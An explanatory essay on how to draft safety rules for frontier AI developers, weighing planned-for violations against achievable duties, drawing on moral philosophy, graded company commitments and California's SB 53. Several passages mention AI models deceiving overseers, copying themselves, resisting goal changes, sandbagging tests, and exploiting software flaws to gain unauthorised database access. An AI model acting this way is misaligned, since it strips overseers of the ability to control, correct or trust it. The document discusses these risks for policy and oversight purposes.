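# Designing oversight rules for frontier AI developers: planning for violations or asking for what developers can do

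## What is the choice between planning for violations and asking for what developers can do?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. Several governments now write safety rules for these companies, and anyone drafting one has to assume something about whether developers will obey it. A drafter who expects some developers to break the rule will choose its duties, checks and punishments with them in mind. If the drafter instead expects developers to do what they can, the work is to find duties within their reach and explain them well. The two approaches will produce quite different laws, even if the drafters want the same thing.

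### The companies and the harms

Legislators need a more measurable test than "near the limit", and they have mostly settled on computing power. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The European Union (EU) sets its threshold at a tenth of that computing power, low enough to cover every frontier model of July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

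Computing power is a rough stand-in for danger. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because nobody can reliably predict which models will have dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, which is why computing power was adopted instead.

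Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers only about five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI also trains frontier models, as do several Chinese companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent among the most capable as of March 2025. Because there are so few developers, predicting whether they will obey the rules means predicting how particular firms will behave.

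The harms in view are large ones. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU's guide for developers of advanced models, list four risks that a developer must always examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

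California's legislators set the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that existing models did not appear to have such dangerous capabilities. By November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) described once-hypothetical risks as documented concerns. Models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

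Much of the debate concerns three sets of rules. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework (their own document on how they will assess and limit severe risks). The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission began enforcing those duties on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily promised to adopt internal controls, outside audits and board-level review, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

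### The three parts of a rule

An oversight rule consists of a requirement, a way of finding breaches and a consequence for them. For a speed limit, these are the number on the sign, the camera and the fine. If the authorities remove the cameras, the rule drivers face soon changes, even though the sign stays the same.

Anderljung and colleagues divided the regulator's work in nearly the same way. They called for a process that sets safety standards, registration and reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and mechanisms that secure compliance. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. To secure compliance, they considered voluntary certification, an authority with the power to punish, and a licence that developers would need before releasing a model or perhaps before building it.

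Breaches of AI rules are harder to find than breaches of traffic rules, and how hard depends on the requirement. Anyone can check whether a company has put a safety framework on its website, but hardly anyone can check whether it tested a model with care. The tests take place inside the company, on a model that outsiders do not yet have, and a careless test can produce much the same report as a careful one. A drafter who changes the requirement from publishing to testing therefore also has to rethink how to check compliance.

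### Why a developer fails to comply

Noncompliance means failure to do what a rule requires. It can come from inability, unwillingness or error, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing for the others.

Developers may fail to follow a rule because they are unable to. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The objection is strong for a model that the public can download, because the developer can't shut down copies on other people's machines, and a fine wouldn't change that. Time, guidance, research money or a different requirement can help. If the possible harm is too grave to wait for any of those, the government can forbid the activity until somebody has learned to do it safely.

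An unwilling developer knows how to run the assessment but doesn't want to spend weeks on it. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, whom Rugaber and colleagues quote, blames "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions that harm the public. More guidance won't change such a company's calculation, but a higher expected penalty, the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, will. A one-in-ten chance of a $50 million fine is an expected penalty of $5 million, and a developer that thinks only about money will skip the assessment whenever skipping it is worth more than that. The government can also remove the choice by having somebody else run the assessment.

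Some developers try to comply and are able to, but make mistakes. Samwald and colleagues mention that software bugs, or a model's refusal to do a test task, can make the model look less capable than it is. A team that misses such a bug will report in good faith that a dangerous model is safe. Repeat runs, enough staff and a second team reviewing the results all reduce this kind of failure. Punishment may make people more careful, but it may also make them slower to admit a mistake. California and the EU both make some allowance for honest mistakes. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice do not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident.

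All three causes can lead to a missing or poor assessment, which makes it hard for a regulator to tell them apart. A company that does not want to comply has an incentive to claim that it cannot, and, as Ziosi observes, much of the expertise needed to judge that claim is inside the companies. A regulator that always accepts the claim loosens the rule for companies that are unwilling to comply, but one that never accepts it will sometimes punish a company for failing to do something nobody could have done.

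### Two approaches to drafting

Planning for violations means expecting some developers to break a rule and choosing its content, checks and sanctions accordingly. The drafter worries most that developers will be unwilling to comply, and asks what would happen to the public if the least scrupulous one ignored the rule.

Asking for achievable conduct means requiring only what a developer has the knowledge, means and time to do. A drafter who takes this approach worries more about inability and error. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, makes a related case for starting with compulsory disclosure, on the ground that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Developers can disclose their current practices even if nobody can yet prescribe what they should do next year.

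Planning for violations and asking for what developers can do are both compatible with strict or lenient rules, where strictness means how much a rule demands of those who obey it. A company with billions in revenue can meet a duty that occupies thirty engineers for two months, but that duty is not lenient. A drafter who expects violations may respond with something as mild as a confidential hotline for employees.

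### One rule, written twice

One possible rule is "assess every new model for loss of human control before release". Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Even with that definition, a drafter still has nearly everything to decide.

A drafter who expects some developers to skip or rig the assessment will not want them to assess their own models. The regulator therefore picks outside testers, and the developer must give them the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer also needs the regulator's permission before release, which is known as prior approval. If the regulator makes no decision, the model stays unreleased. Breaches are easy to spot because any model on sale without a permit is in breach. The penalty is a heavy fine and withdrawal of the model.

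The US government did something close to this kind of blocking in June 2026, when it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls. This effectively took them off the market, and the government then worked with the company on security before making them available (Fortune, 2026). That was a single intervention over security, whereas a standing rule would do something similar to every new model from every developer.

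This is also the source of its main drawback. Honest developers must wait in the same queue as dishonest ones, and the wait depends on the supply of qualified testers. Those testers may know less about the model than the people who built it. A deeper problem is that, as Bommasani and colleagues note, AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. If nobody can reliably measure loss-of-control risk, a regulator with a veto must either refuse every model or issue permits that give little assurance of safety. Blocking release also has no effect on a model that the developer uses only in-house, where the developer could just as easily lose control of it.

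Now suppose the drafter expects developers to be able and willing. The developer does the assessment itself, and the drafter's effort goes into telling it how. Much of the *Code of Practice* reads like a model for this version, and its steps are concrete enough to follow:

1. The developer writes down scenarios in which control could fail. A model might deceive its overseers, for example, or copy itself, or resist changes to its goals.
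2. It tests the model under conditions close to real use, with techniques that make it harder for the model to underperform on purpose. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high".
3. It compares the result with risk tiers that it has defined in measurable terms, and it leaves a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
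4. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it holds the model back or restricts it, adds safeguards and starts again from the scenarios.

Samwald and colleagues also consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and they describe a suitable tester as someone with, for instance, a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Time to adjust before enforcement begins helps too. The European Commission describes a full year, from August 2025, in which the AI Act's duties for advanced models applied but the Commission's enforcement powers did not. For a developer whose problem is inexperience, this guidance and extra time are more useful than a threat.

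An unwilling developer can go through the same four steps and learn nothing. Because it also decides what counts as acceptable, it can define its tiers so that its next model falls comfortably below them. The two versions differ more in who must be convinced than in the size of any fine. The version for violators requires the developer to convince someone else before release, while the version for willing developers requires it to convince itself and write down why.

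Asking developers for what is achievable also risks asking only for what they already do. Brookings says that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. The law makes a loss of control reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, but much can go wrong without causing either. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving an OpenAI system. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake to narrow it from SB 1047.

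The importance of these risks depends on how many developers are unwilling and how bad one skipped assessment could be. If five of six developers would do the work properly, a rule that asks for what developers can do gets five good assessments without a queue but leaves one model unexamined. That gap matters more than it would for most products, because a single uncontrollable model could cause the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent. A rule that plans for violations protects against the sixth developer only if the outside test can detect the danger.

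### Mixing the two

A drafter can combine the two versions, because the requirement, the checks and the consequence can each rest on a different assumption. The four-step procedure could stay as written, including its 20 days and its guidance, while outside testers repeat a sample of the work and any developer that skips the procedure faces a large fine. The requirement would then suit a company that wants to comply, even though the fine is meant for one that does not.

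Existing rules mix the two approaches. The Code of Practice pairs its procedure with independent outside evaluators, though it allows for a developer failing to appoint qualified ones. The AI Act behind it carries fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Bommasani and colleagues called California's blend "trust but verify". Companies there design their own safety practices, and the state gets the means to check their claims. The White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has requirements that companies can meet and an outside auditor to find breaches, but breaches carry no legal consequences.

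Combining the two approaches is difficult because a change to one part of a rule alters how developers respond to the others. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. The penalty encourages the developer to keep its promises but also to make fewer of them, so a legislature that punishes broken promises may have to set a minimum for what developers must promise.

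## Should a regulator treat expected violations as fixed facts?

A drafter who plans for violations starts from a forecast, such as "one of these six companies will probably skip the assessment". Philosophers disagree about whether a forecast of wrongdoing can change what the wrongdoer ought to do. If it can, people can escape their duties by being unreliable, but if they must ignore it, they may end up in disasters they could see coming. The dispute began with individuals who know their own weaknesses, but the answer is different when a second party, such as a regulator, has to act on the forecast.

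### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example is an academic who puts things off. Holly Smith devised the first version in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will find a less helpful reader and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes them, the student will get no offer. The professor can write the comments, but if she agreed to, she would not. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a variation in 1986, in which the professor has to decide whether to referee a manuscript.

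Possibilists think the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her over time. Actualists think she should decline, because what she ought to do depends on what she would in fact do after each choice, and declining would turn out better for the student.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. A professor who agrees because possibilists tell her to will bring about the worst of the three results, and they would still tell her to agree however terrible that result was. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, and may also have a conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to write them.

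Actualists have the opposite problem of excusing people from duties because of those people's own vices. On their view, a conscientious colleague would have a duty to help the student, but the professor has no such duty because of being unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one now, although he could kill nobody. An actualist has to say that he ought to kill the one.

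How bad each view looks depends on how far apart the outcomes are. In a 2024 discussion on the economics site Econlib, Kevin Corcoran observes that possibilism looks worst when the second-best outcome is nearly as good as the best and the worst is far below both. Safety testing of frontier models may well fit this pattern. Using outside testers takes time and money, but releasing a dangerous model that nobody has examined could kill many people.

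### "I won't" does not refute "you ought"

In *Utopophobia*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2014) defends demanding standards of justice against the complaint that people will never live up to them. He accepts for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, but he argues that people can have duties they are unlikely to fulfil. He writes, for example, that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, even though the chance that he will is close to zero.

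Estlund makes the same point about morality with a character called Messy Bill, who is too lazy and selfish to bring himself to take out his rubbish. Bill's laziness doesn't release him from the duty. *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020) describes a queue of people behind Bill with the same excuse, which doesn't release any of them either, even if the queue contains the whole human race. By this reasoning, if every developer skipped its safety assessments, none of them would be excused.

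Estlund doesn't think we should plan as if people will do their duty. He separates aspirational theory, which is about what people ought to do whether or not they will, from concessive theory, which is about what to do given that they will fall short. For example, a professor who is offered some work ought to accept it and do it, but given that she won't do it, she ought not to accept.

A surgeon ought to cut the patient open and sew him up again, but a surgeon who isn't going to sew ought not to cut. These judgments are compatible because the first is about doing both. Estlund argues that, in the same way, a society may have a duty to build an institution and comply with it, yet it may be wrong to build it if people will not comply. So even if the best arrangement would be for developers to assess their own models honestly, it does not follow that a legislature should enact self-assessment.

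### The professor's assistant

The most useful reply for a regulator is David Enoch's *Against Utopianism* (2018). Enoch begins by agreeing with Estlund that the professor's tendency to procrastinate does not cancel her duty to accept the work and finish it on time.

He then gives the professor an assistant, who decides whether to accept requests on her behalf. The assistant knows that the professor will probably not deliver, and so ought to decline. The professor's expected failure does not change her own duty, but it does change what the assistant ought to do. This is not concessive theory, because the assistant is not making allowances for any weakness of their own.

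Enoch extends this into a general principle, which he calls Merely Circumstances. When you decide what to do, you should treat the expected behaviour of third parties like any other fact about your situation. Whether their behaviour is wrong makes no difference in itself. Suppose a child is drowning in a pool and you know that neither the lifeguard nor anyone else will help. You have to jump in, whether or not the lifeguard is breaking a duty.

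The last step applies the argument to politics, which always involves more than one agent. Citizens who are unlikely to fulfil a duty still have it. But the state is a different agent, and it would be unwise to make rules that ignore what citizens will probably do.

Possibilists can accept all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the possibilist Fred Feldman, in which an ornery child always does the opposite of what adults tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. He ought to turn right, but nobody should tell him to. Actualists and possibilists disagree about how a person's own future choices affect that person's duties, so a regulator can plan for a developer's violations without taking a side.

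Estlund (2020), in *Replies to critics*, also grants that proposals to set up institutions that people won't comply with are obviously ill-founded. He disputes only that questions about compliance are the central ones in political philosophy, which makes little difference to someone drafting a law.

### Applying the argument to a developer and its regulator

The developer is in the professor's position and the regulator is in the assistant's. The regulator has to choose between relying on the developer's assessment of whether humans could lose control of a model and sending outside testers. The chance that the developer will skip the assessment doesn't weaken its duty to do it, but affects which option the regulator should choose.

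Enoch's assistant is almost certain about the professor, whereas a regulator has only a probability, and it can have good reason to check a developer that it thinks will probably comply. Suppose an honest assessment by the developer is worth 10 to the public, because the developer knows its model best. Outside testing is worth 7, and relying on a developer that skips the work is worth minus 50. If the developer is 90% likely to comply, relying on it has an expected value of 4, so the regulator should use outside testing. Relying on the developer is better only if the chance of compliance is above 95%. If poor testers make outside testing worth only 2, that threshold falls to about 87%.

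The argument supports checks better than it supports punishment. Enoch limits his principle to third parties, and a developer is a third party when the question is how to protect the public. The public is just as exposed whether a developer botches an assessment by accident or skips it on purpose, so the regulator can order a second test without deciding who was at fault. Fault may matter when the regulator considers a fine, because it is then deciding how to treat the developer. A forecast of violations can justify an inspection, but it doesn't show that a developer has done anything to deserve a penalty.

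Developers can use Enoch's argument too. A company might say that delaying its model would protect nobody because its rivals will release dangerous models anyway. This has some force, since the rivals' conduct is part of the company's circumstances, and Enoch accepts that some duties depend on what others do. For example, if two employees agree to report an abusive boss together, each may have a duty to come forward only if the other does. The argument might excuse a company from a delay whose benefits depend on rivals also waiting, but it doesn't excuse the company from testing its own model, which could be dangerous whatever the rivals do.

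### The forecast depends on the rule

Violations are not fixed just because a regulator treats them as facts about the situation. Enoch gives the example of a road where the best maximum speed would be 110 kilometres per hour. If drivers tend to exceed the limit by about 10%, it may be better to set it at 100 so that they drive at 110.

Lowering a speed limit to allow for speeding works only if drivers still go 10% over the limit after the sign changes. They may decide the new limit is silly and carry on at 121, the speed they would have driven under the old one. The lower limit then slows only the people who obey it. A regulator could make the same mistake with the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. If developers usually did four-fifths of what the Code asked, the regulator might ask for 25 days to get 20. But its evidence would come from a 20-day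 rule, and developers might respond to a 25-day rule by doing a smaller share of what it asked, or by looking for a way around it.

The regulator therefore needs a separate forecast for every rule it is considering. *Making Sense of Full Compliance* (Moen, 2022) cites the philosopher David Schmidtz's point that to choose a principle is to choose a compliance problem. Actualists face a similar demand, because they judge each option by what would happen if somebody took it, and a small change in the description of the option can change the answer. The forecast "developers will skip the assessment" is too vague to use. A more useful one would be that a particular developer would skip it if it took 20 days, nobody repeated the work and the largest fine was $1 million. Changing any of those conditions could change what the developer does. The tone of the rule could too, since a company that wants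 to comply may cooperate less if the regulator treats it as a suspect.

Comparing too few options can also mislead a regulator. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill somebody at home, and if he didn't gamble, he would kill. If we compare only gambling with not gambling, it seems that he ought to gamble, even though going to work would be better. A legislature that compares a weak safety rule only with no rule may likewise conclude that it should pass the weak one, even though a rule with stronger duties and outside checks might have been better.

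### When expected disobedience pays

The objection that actualists excuse people because of their vices also applies to a regulator that adapts its rules to bad behaviour. If the regulator drops a testing requirement because a developer has a reputation for ignoring such requirements, the developer benefits from that reputation, and other companies will see that it did.

Enoch acknowledges that treating expected violations as background facts may encourage more of them, while acting as though people will comply may encourage compliance. He thinks the regulator should still treat an expected violation as a circumstance, but should weigh how its own response will affect future behaviour along with the other consequences.

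That effect is likely to be larger for AI developers than for drivers. One driver can't raise the speed limit by speeding, because the authorities look at the behaviour of thousands of people. There are so few frontier developers that the regulator's forecast depends heavily on each one. A large developer therefore has a reason to seem certain to defy a rule, since it could hope to get the rule changed that way.

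The regulator can choose a response that removes most of this reward. When the assistant declines on the professor's behalf, the professor gets out of some work. A regulator that expects a developer to skip its assessment can instead hand the work to outside testers, bill the developer and hold back the release until the testers finish. The developer then saves neither time nor money by being unreliable. Expected disobedience can also lead to a stricter rule, as it does in Enoch's speed-limit example.

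A developer might go further and make itself unable to comply. Estlund discusses a case from the philosopher Nicholas Southwood in which a man, whom Estlund calls Scheming Bill, arranges things so that any attempt to take out his own rubbish will fail. Estlund thinks Bill may no longer have a duty to do what has become impossible, but did wrong when he set up the obstacle. A developer would be doing something similar if it dismissed its evaluation team and then said it had nobody to run the tests. The regulator should attach a duty to the earlier decision, for example by requiring the developer to keep a qualified team. Likewise, a duty to assess a model that the public can download has to apply before release, while the developer can still withhold it.

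Another reason not to lower a duty to match a forecast is that when people will not meet a standard, this may count against their behaviour and not against the standard, as Estlund (2011) points out in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*. If a law asks only for what developers would do anyway, they will all comply, and the public will learn nothing from the compliance record about what is missing. Estlund later made a similar argument about justice. Suppose a society suffered from widespread racism that nobody could remove, and had the best institutions for those conditions. If justice meant only doing what is best given other people's failings, Estlund argues, we would have to call those institutions just.

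### The regulator's own failures

A regulator may also expect to fail at its own job, for example by lacking the staff to investigate or backing down when a large company threatens to sue. Corcoran argues on Econlib that we should judge policies by what governments will actually do. Senator Bernie Sanders had claimed that a $100 billion tax on Bill Gates could end homelessness and provide safe drinking water for everyone in the United States. Corcoran answers that $100 billion is only 1.7% of what the federal government already spends in a year, and that the government has not ended homelessness with the money it has.

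A voter can reason this way about the government because the government is somebody else, but a regulator can't reason this way about itself. A regulator that says "We won't enforce this rule, so we have no duty to enforce it" is making the professor's excuse, and Estlund's answer to her applies here too.

The regulator still has to decide what to do if it will not enforce the rule. The dispute between actualists and possibilists does matter here, because the same agent would adopt the rule and fail to enforce it. An unenforced rule could be the worst available option, since it would burden honest developers and give the public false confidence. An actualist would then tell the regulator not to adopt it. Estlund could agree, as a concession, while insisting that the regulator had failed in its duty.

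A government also consists of several agents. A legislature writes the law, an agency enforces it, and different people may run both a few years later. Enoch calls agents with such close ties "entangled". He thinks no general formula covers them, and we have to ask separately what each one ought to do. A legislature can treat an agency's weakness as a circumstance, much as the assistant does with the professor. But if the legislature caused the weakness by cutting the agency's budget, it is partly forecasting the results of its own conduct. It could restore the budget. It could also choose a rule that still works if the agency is inactive, such as prior approval, though that would not help if the agency approved everything.

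Two agents can also excuse each other. Estlund imagines two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die unless one cuts and the other stitches. Both are going golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, since nobody will stitch the wound, and Patch has no wound to stitch. Neither seems to have broken a duty, but the patient dies. Estlund concludes that a moral requirement covers the two doctors' actions together without falling on either doctor alone.

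A regulator and developers could get into the same position. The regulator hires no reviewers because it expects developers to send useless records, and the developers keep useless records because they expect nobody to read them. Both forecasts are correct, and each helps make the other true. Slice can't change Patch's plans by turning up at the hospital, but a regulator might change developers' plans by hiring the reviewers first, which would remove their reason for keeping poor records.

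### Starting from full compliance

The political philosopher John Rawls started from the opposite assumption. In his theory of a perfectly just society, nearly everyone complies with the principles of justice. A regulator who assumed full compliance would set the limit on Enoch's road at 110. Critics complain that Rawls assumes away the problem of getting people to comply, which is one of the hardest in politics.

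Moen defends the assumption by explaining that Rawls used it to work out each person's fair share, which is the amount that person would have to contribute if everybody did their part. Nobody can demand more in the name of fairness just because others have shirked. Rawls also thought that if people could not bring themselves to follow a principle willingly, that was a reason to choose another. He thought their willingness depended on knowing that others would comply too, and that the law could give them this assurance. Checks on AI developers could therefore also help the willing ones, by showing them that their rivals are not gaining an advantage by cheating.

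Suppose six developers have to fund a joint testing centre that costs $60 million a year. Each developer's fair share is $10 million. If one refuses to pay, the other five would each have to pay $12 million to keep the centre open. On Rawls's view, fairness can't require them to pay the extra $2 million.

Enoch gives a reason why this unfairness doesn't settle the question, in his reply to Liam Murphy, who defends a similar limit on how much people must give to famine relief. The unfairness is between the people who should contribute, but someone in desperate need also has a claim on them, and that claim doesn't shrink when one of them fails to contribute. If closing the centre would put the public in danger, the government could charge the five developers the extra money for now and recover it from the sixth. Moen himself concludes that fair shares can limit what we ask of people but can't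 serve as a target for real institutions, because people will game the rules and enforcing fairness can sometimes leave everyone worse off.

### How many developers will accept the rule?

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it fits the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, so they have to say how many people must accept the rules for acceptance to count as general. If everyone accepted them, there would be no need for rules about dealing with violators, so the best set might contain no inspections or fines.

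In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker judged rules by assuming that 90% of people accept them, and admitted that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. In 2006, Michael Ridge proposed comparing rules by their average results across every level of acceptance, from 0% to 100%. This avoids picking a number, but it gives weight to levels that nobody expects.

Percentages are also awkward for a small industry, since 90% of six developers is 5.4. If each of the six is 95% likely to comply, and their decisions are independent, there is still about a one in four chance that at least one won't. The decisions may well not be independent, since competition could push several companies to break the rule at once. A drafter can check how a proposed rule would work with six, five or four developers obeying it, and ask which companies are most likely not to comply. Noncompliance by the company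 with the most capable model could matter more than noncompliance by two of the others.

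## How well have frontier developers kept the safety rules they accepted?

A regulator that wants to forecast violations has only a few years of evidence. Sixteen companies made safety promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and twelve have published safety frameworks. Researchers have graded both the promises and the frameworks. Since January 2026, California law has also required the largest developers to follow their frameworks. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking that law, which OpenAI denies, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

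### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies also promised to label AI-generated content, publicly report their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

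In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned this text into a scoring rubric. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and kept the original wording of each. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. They scored 16 companies, for a total of 480 scores.

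The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (4 points). The top six companies, which all scored at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The average therefore understates how well frontier developers did, because it includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce that a frontier law would probably not cover.

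Companies did worst at protecting model weights, which was scored on three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. The average score was 17%, or about 8 of the 48 points available across all 16 companies. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the scores don't show that companies broke almost half of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it in detail. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024 and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Excluding those sources was fair to the companies, since each one controlled what it published, but it could also inflate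 their scores, because a company could earn a point by describing a practice that it carried out badly.

Some of the promises also fitted the companies poorly. Wang and colleagues point out that the weight-security commitment made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it would have covered none of the models of a company that never overtook the leaders. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

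The low scores are better evidence of poor checking than of cheating. Nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments, and two years later outsiders still couldn't tell whether companies had kept many of them, or whether the commitments had changed what the companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report their progress, for instance six months after signing. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside audits, which the 2023 commitments lacked.

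### What the safety frameworks promise

A safety framework can be more precise than a promise to the White House, because a company writes it about its own models and procedures. Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

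Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. This came to 54%, three times the median, with large differences between the four parts of a framework:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
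|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding possible risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (measuring risks) | 17% | 39% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any way to measure them. Most made almost no commitments to search for risks that nobody had yet identified. On loss of control, they tended to describe open research questions instead of safeguards. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

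Stelling and colleagues graded how stringent the companies' promises were and did not check whether the companies kept them. The scores therefore don't show that any company broke its framework. A company that scored 8% might have kept every promise it made, and one that scored 34% might have broken several.

The scores also depend on the criteria used. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped propose the risk management scheme behind them, and other experts might have weighted the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field without the decades of practice that aviation and nuclear power have had.

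The gap between 18% and 54% is still useful to a drafter who wants to ask for what developers can do. If one developer has promised to appoint a senior risk officer, its rivals will find it harder to argue that doing so is impractical. This argument is strongest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries, and weaker for measuring risk, where developers may need methods that don't exist yet. A company may also have promised something it can't do.

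Companies can also weaken a framework without breaking it. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments less specific or less demanding, often without a clear justification. Without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company revised a commitment because it had learned the commitment was a bad idea or because it found the commitment inconvenient.

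The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best score and praised its framework as comparatively detailed, but urged the company to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of its policy. A company that withdraws a promise before it falls due hasn't broken it, so a count of breaches won't include the change.

### What SB 53 requires

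SB 53 turned large developers' frameworks into legal obligations. The law covers a company once it starts training a frontier model. The computing total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The California Department of Technology must recommend every year, beginning by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects:

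- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- applying safeguards in response to the test results
- reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
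- identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing the risks of in-house use, including models that get around oversight

The law sets the topics developers must address but lets them decide what to say about each. According to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. This partly addresses the complaint about unexplained revisions, although nobody has to approve the justification.

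Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day it releases the model. The report must include basic information, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical report that companies usually publish with a model. It may leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what it removed and why.

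Developers disclose less to the public about risks from using their models in-house. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps the summaries confidential.

The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. A developer has 15 days to report one after discovering it, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

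- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last can apply before anyone suffers harm, so the incident reports will leave out many near misses that would help a regulator forecast worse events.

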